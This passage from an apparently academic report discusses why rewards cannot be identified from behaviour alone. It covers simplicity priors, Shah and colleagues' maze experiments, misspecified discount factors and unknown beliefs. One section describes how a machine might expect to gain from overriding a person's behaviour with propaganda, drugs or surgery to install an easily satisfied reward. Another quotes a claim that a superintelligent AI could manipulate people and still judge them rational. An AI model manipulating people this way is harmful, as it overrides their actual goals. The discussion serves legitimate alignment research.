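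An exclusion restriction is a weaker assumption than a complete ban on labels. Knowing that the reward is the same in two particular states may be enough. In the two-room example, the greedy planner already fails if the bonus for pressing button 2 in room 1 is the same whether the doors are open or locked. Abbring and Daljord also show that these restrictions have testable consequences: some patterns of choice would contradict the model. But we couldn't tell from a contradiction whether the restriction or another part of the model was wrong.

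Observation alone can't settle which states count as the same, because people sometimes care about their circumstances. A myopic agent that enjoys pressing button 2 only while the doors are open behaves, in both environments, just like the agent that looks forward to being in room 2. A learner that disregards the label would be wrong about what the myopic agent wants. Similarly, suppose the student has three pages written and ten days left. This is the same state in a term with one deadline as in a term with two if the student cares only about finishing, but not if a second deadline makes the writing itself unpleasant. A learner that treats the two as one state has therefore assumed something about what the student cares about, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

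| Decomposition | Do several environments rule it out? | Assumption behind the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy planner, reward for the observed actions | Yes | The reward does not depend on the environment's label |
| Anti-greedy planner, negative of that reward | Yes | The reward does not depend on the label |
| Indifferent planner with one fixed policy, zero reward | Yes | The policy does not depend on the label |
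| Greedy planner, reward that depends on the label | No | Excluding it takes a prior judgement about which states are the same |
| Indifferent planner that computes the agent's policy, zero reward | No | Excluding it takes a planner that responds to the reward |
| Negated planner, negated reward | No | Excluding it takes λ > 0, or more generally a person who tends to pursue what they want |

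## What must still be assumed about the planner

Since no number of environments can rule out the negated pair or the reward-ignoring planner q, a learner needs some further assumption to exclude them. Researchers disagree about whether this is an ordinary modelling assumption or a normative one in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. A modelling assumption, such as that two quantities are linearly related, is a guess about the facts, and more data could overturn it. A normative assumption defines what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake, which observations cannot refute. The main candidates for the further assumption are that the planner is simple, that it is close to optimal, and that it follows a known formula.

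### Simplicity

The planner q is longer than the true pair only by the instruction to discard its input. A simplicity prior typically halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of description, so if that instruction takes ten bits, the prior favours the true pair over q by about a thousand to one. More observations never change these odds because both hypotheses make the same predictions, but the odds may already be good enough.

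A reward-ignoring planner can wrap any program that produces the person's behaviour, and the shortest such program may not consist of the true planner and the true reward. Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, but not that the true pair is longer than they are. If the true pair is the shortest way to generate the behaviour, a search that tried programs in order of length would reach it before any degenerate pair, because a degenerate pair has to wrap a program for the policy, and that program would be at least as long as the true pair.

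Conjecture 9 denies this, but the arguments for it are weaker than the proofs of the two propositions. The true pair is certainly complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the conjecture depends on whether a shorter pair produces the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple method for separating goals from irrationality. But physicists haven't completed their theory either, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is a poor guide in physics.

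The comparison with physics also supports a broader objection. A physical theory combines laws with initial conditions, much as a decomposition combines a planner with a reward, and it too has degenerate alternatives. One starts from a void and has a single law that lists everything that will ever happen. Another puts all of history into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest description of history, so something like Proposition 7 also holds in physics. If physicists can still rely on Occam's razor, perhaps a learner can use it to infer rewards.

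Armstrong and Mindermann's better argument is that the true planner-reward pair contains information that the degenerate pairs lack. From the true pair, a learner can calculate the person's regret in every state, and so the size of every mistake. The degenerate pairs give only trivial answers: no regret anywhere for the first two, and the same maximal regret at every step for the anti-greedy pair. The true pair must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that outputs both the policy and the full list of mistakes. That makes it longer than the shortest program for the policy alone, unless there is a short way to calculate the mistakes from the policy. But if the shortest program for the policy is already the true planner applied to the true reward, the mistakes can easily be calculated from that program, so the argument is partly circular. Nobody has found a short calculation,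 which is some evidence that none exists, but nobody knows the shortest program for a person's policy either.

I find two other considerations more damaging to simplicity.

Many decompositions are probably about as short as the true one, so the true one would need some special reason to be the shortest. In physics there may be such a reason, since the world presumably runs on laws that stay the same whatever the initial conditions. It is less plausible that a brain contains a reward and a separate planner that pursues it. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might have a dozen interacting parts, and someone would still have to decide which of them were the person's goals. Observing the person in more environments makes a bare list of actions too long to be the shortest program, but it doesn't ensure that the shortest program separates the reward from the planner correctly.

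Simplicity gives no principled reason to choose one sign over the other. By Proposition 8, the true pair and its negative are about equally long, and which is a few bits shorter depends on the programming language.

### Near-optimality and known rewards

Shah and colleagues tested two other assumptions, that the person is close to optimal and that the learner knows the person's reward in some tasks. They used random 14 × 14 grid mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. The simulated agents included an optimal one, a myopic one, two that overvalued the near future, and two that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a noisy version, for twelve in all. The learner was given 8,000 demonstrations from one kind of agent and used a neural network as its model of the planner. They then measured how much true reward a perfect planner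 would earn by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

To build in near-optimality, they first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together until both fitted the demonstrations. The inferred rewards earned 86.4% of the maximum on average. Without the first step, the same joint training earned 2.6%. In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah said that a random reward would earn about zero in these mazes, so training without that step recovered almost no information about the agents' goals.

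When Shah and colleagues kept the rewards but moved the walls, the learner without the optimal starting point still predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the learner with it. For the myopic agent, the figures were 62.8% and 56.1%. The multi-environment reply depends on new environments exposing false decompositions, but here the decomposition with the worthless reward predicted behavior better in them. However, each training task had its own reward, so the experiment tests the case where tasks share a planner but not a reward. A learner that had to explain many mazes with one reward would have had fewer ways to go wrong, although it could still have learned the pair with both planner and reward negated.

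The learner with known rewards was told the reward in 7,000 of the tasks, learned the planner from those, and inferred the reward in the other 1,000. It earned 89.5%. Shah told Filan that this was a smaller advantage than expected, given that known rewards remove the theoretical obstacle.

Both methods did better on average than training the network to imitate a fixed kind of agent, which averaged 79.7% when that agent was Boltzmann-rational and 67.0% when it was optimal. Assuming an optimal agent earned 87.3% when the agent was optimal but only 8.5% when it was Boltzmann-rational. Learning the planner also lost some reward, because the network only approximated a planner. With an exact planner, the reward inferred from the optimal agent earned 98.1%, against 86.9% for the learner with known rewards. Shah and colleagues judged that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.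 But the exact planner needed the right assumption about the agent, and it earned only 8.7% for the Boltzmann-rational one.

"Close to optimal" also has no exact meaning in this experiment. Filan pointed out that how far the network can move from its starting point depends on details such as the length of training. Shah agreed that a direct penalty for moving away from the optimal planner would be easier to control.

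It may sometimes be realistic to assume that the reward is known. Filan described experiments in which economists pay their subjects in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to someone who maximises expected utility, which isn't generally true of money. The experimenter then knows the reward up to its scale, provided that the subject would rather have a ticket than nothing. That preference fixes the sign of the reward, and the experimenter takes it for granted, as everyone does with lottery tickets, rather than inferring it from the subject's choices.

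### A fixed model of behaviour

A learner can assume a formula for the planner instead of learning it, as the theorems on two environments do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any such formula will be wrong in practice, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. They therefore derive, for each of the standard formulas, necessary and sufficient conditions on how a person's policy may depart from it before the inferred reward becomes faulty. They also cite experiments in which wrong formulas led to large errors in the reward, and better formulas to smaller ones.

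An example constructed for this report shows how a wrong discount factor can mislead a learner. A Boltzmann-rational person with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5 values prize A at 1 and prize B at 3. Offered A now or nothing, the person takes A with probability 0.731. Offered A now or B two steps later, they value the delayed B at 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 and take A with probability 0.562. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 infers from the first choice that A is worth 1, and from the second that B is worth 0.75/0.9² = 0.93. If it could give the person either prize immediately, it would therefore give them A, although they value B three times as much.

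A third environment, where the choice is between B now and nothing, reveals the error. The learner expects the person to take B with probability 0.716, but the actual probability is 0.953. The learner's belief about γ is thus an ordinary modelling assumption, at least if B is worth the same to the person whenever it arrives.

If the learner lets the reward vary with the circumstances, it can explain such conflicts away. In the interview with Filan, Shah worried that an observer who saw someone eat cake might infer that the person doesn't care about their health. Filan objected that the observer would also see the person put on a seat belt. Shah replied that an observer who assumed optimal planning would conclude only that the person wants to avoid violent accidents but doesn't mind dying from the effects of eating cake, not that they want a long life. Watching the person in more situations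 would add distinctions to the reward but would not change the assumption of optimality.

### One planner in every environment

Shah and colleagues warn that people may have different biases in different tasks, which makes it harder to choose environments. The environments have to differ enough to reveal the reward, but not so much that the person plans differently in them. Small differences can be enough in principle, as with the two grids used by Rolland and colleagues, which differed only in how often the agent slipped. But small differences in the environment produce small differences in behaviour, which take more data to detect.

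Sometimes the observer has to choose between assuming a constant planner and assuming a constant reward. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a machine that can override a person's behaviour, for instance with propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. Without the override, the person acts optimally for a reward R. After it, they act optimally for a different reward that the machine chose. If the observer assumes that the person always plans rationally, they must conclude that the override changed the person's reward, and that the person is still getting what they want. If they instead assume that the reward stayed constant, they must conclude that the override stopped the person from pursuing it. Both accounts fit everything the person does, but the machine has done harm only under the second.

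The choice also affects what a machine would do. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that assigns even a small probability to the first account may expect to gain from an override, because it can pick a new reward that is very easy to satisfy.

### Unknown beliefs

The planner must also include the person's beliefs about the environment. Filan objected that many human biases are false beliefs about the world, whereas the planner in Shah and colleagues' work receives a correct model of it. Shah replied that a planner can turn the correct model into a false one and then plan with that. This requires no change to the formalism, but it gives the learner another unknown to infer.

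In the two-room example, suppose the agent wants to be in room 2 but always mixes up which button leads to which room. It presses button 2 with probability 0.378 when the doors are open, 0.5 when they are locked and 0.622 when someone has rewired the buttons. An agent with correct beliefs that preferred room 1 would behave the same way. To tell the two apart, the learner needs an environment in which the agent can't be mistaken, perhaps one with a sign above each button, and the learner must then assume that the agent reads the signs correctly.

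*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that unknown beliefs make an agent's choices hard to predict even when the observer knows much more about the agent. The paper assumes that the observer can measure the agent's reward, that the agent chooses optimally given its beliefs, and that those beliefs are correct about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the observer wants to know which it would choose once some patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level.

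The observer can't tell which treatment the AI would choose for patients taking the drug. In the original data, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure without the drug, and the data don't show how the other 60% would respond to treatment if the drug gave them healthy blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that agree on everything in the data but would lead the AI to choose differently. On one, the second treatment succeeds for 80% of patients taking the drug and the first for 20%. On the other, the first succeeds for 80% and the second for 40%. They also prove exactly when an observer can rule a decision out, which is easier if the new conditions were already common in the old environment.

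Watching the AI treat patients who take the drug would answer this question, so additional environments help reveal the agent's beliefs. But an observer who knows the reward and that the agent is optimal may still be unable to predict what it will do in the next environment. A wrong prediction therefore doesn't show that the inferred reward was wrong.

### Are these assumptions normative?

Armstrong and Mindermann's poker player, Alice, shows where the two sides disagree. She calls with a strong hand against a confident Bob, either because she wants the money and trusts the odds, or because she wants Bob to win and trusts his confidence. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each motive. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The second estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. A brain has no variable names,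 and someone reading Alice's program could learn what she wanted only if its variable names meant what they appeared to mean.

Armstrong and Mindermann grant that, in practice, an observer could wait for a hand in which Alice knows that Bob holds the winning cards. If she folds, she presumably wanted the money. But an Alice who wanted Bob to win, and who always acted against her own wishes, would also fold. The observer dismisses this possibility without evidence against it, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people do this constantly. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so if people largely agree about what others want, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* goes further, arguing that a superintelligent AI could predict and manipulate people perfectly, still conclude that they are fully rational, and "not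 be wrong."

An observer who treats people's remarks about their own mistakes as evidence about their reward must assume that they are sincere and know what they want. For example, someone who says that they ought to be exercising instead of watching television seems to be telling the observer that watching television is the mistake. But speaking is also behaviour, so a planner and reward have to explain the remark like any other action.

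Shah gave a better answer in the interview. He conceded that assuming "the same planner" means little unless we also assume the planner is simple or reasonable. But every inference from experience needs a similar assumption. Nobody can prove from past observations that an invisible god won't switch off the sun tomorrow. If we accept such assumptions everywhere else, needing one here is not a special objection to inferring rewards.

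The comparison with induction seems right for the assumption that a person plans tomorrow as they planned today. The hypothesis that a planner has a hidden exception for next Tuesday predicts what the person will do that day, and by Wednesday the observer will know whether the prediction was true. But the negated pair never makes a prediction that the true pair doesn't. Choosing between them therefore doesn't depend on expecting the future to resemble the past, so the comparison with induction doesn't justify the choice.

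The justification is the belief that people generally try to get what they want. This is a normative assumption, but a small one that hardly anyone would reject, and it applies to every environment. Separating a bias from an unusual preference requires larger and more contentious assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of a researcher's questions. An observer who asks the same person on different days whether eating the cake was a mistake may get different answers.
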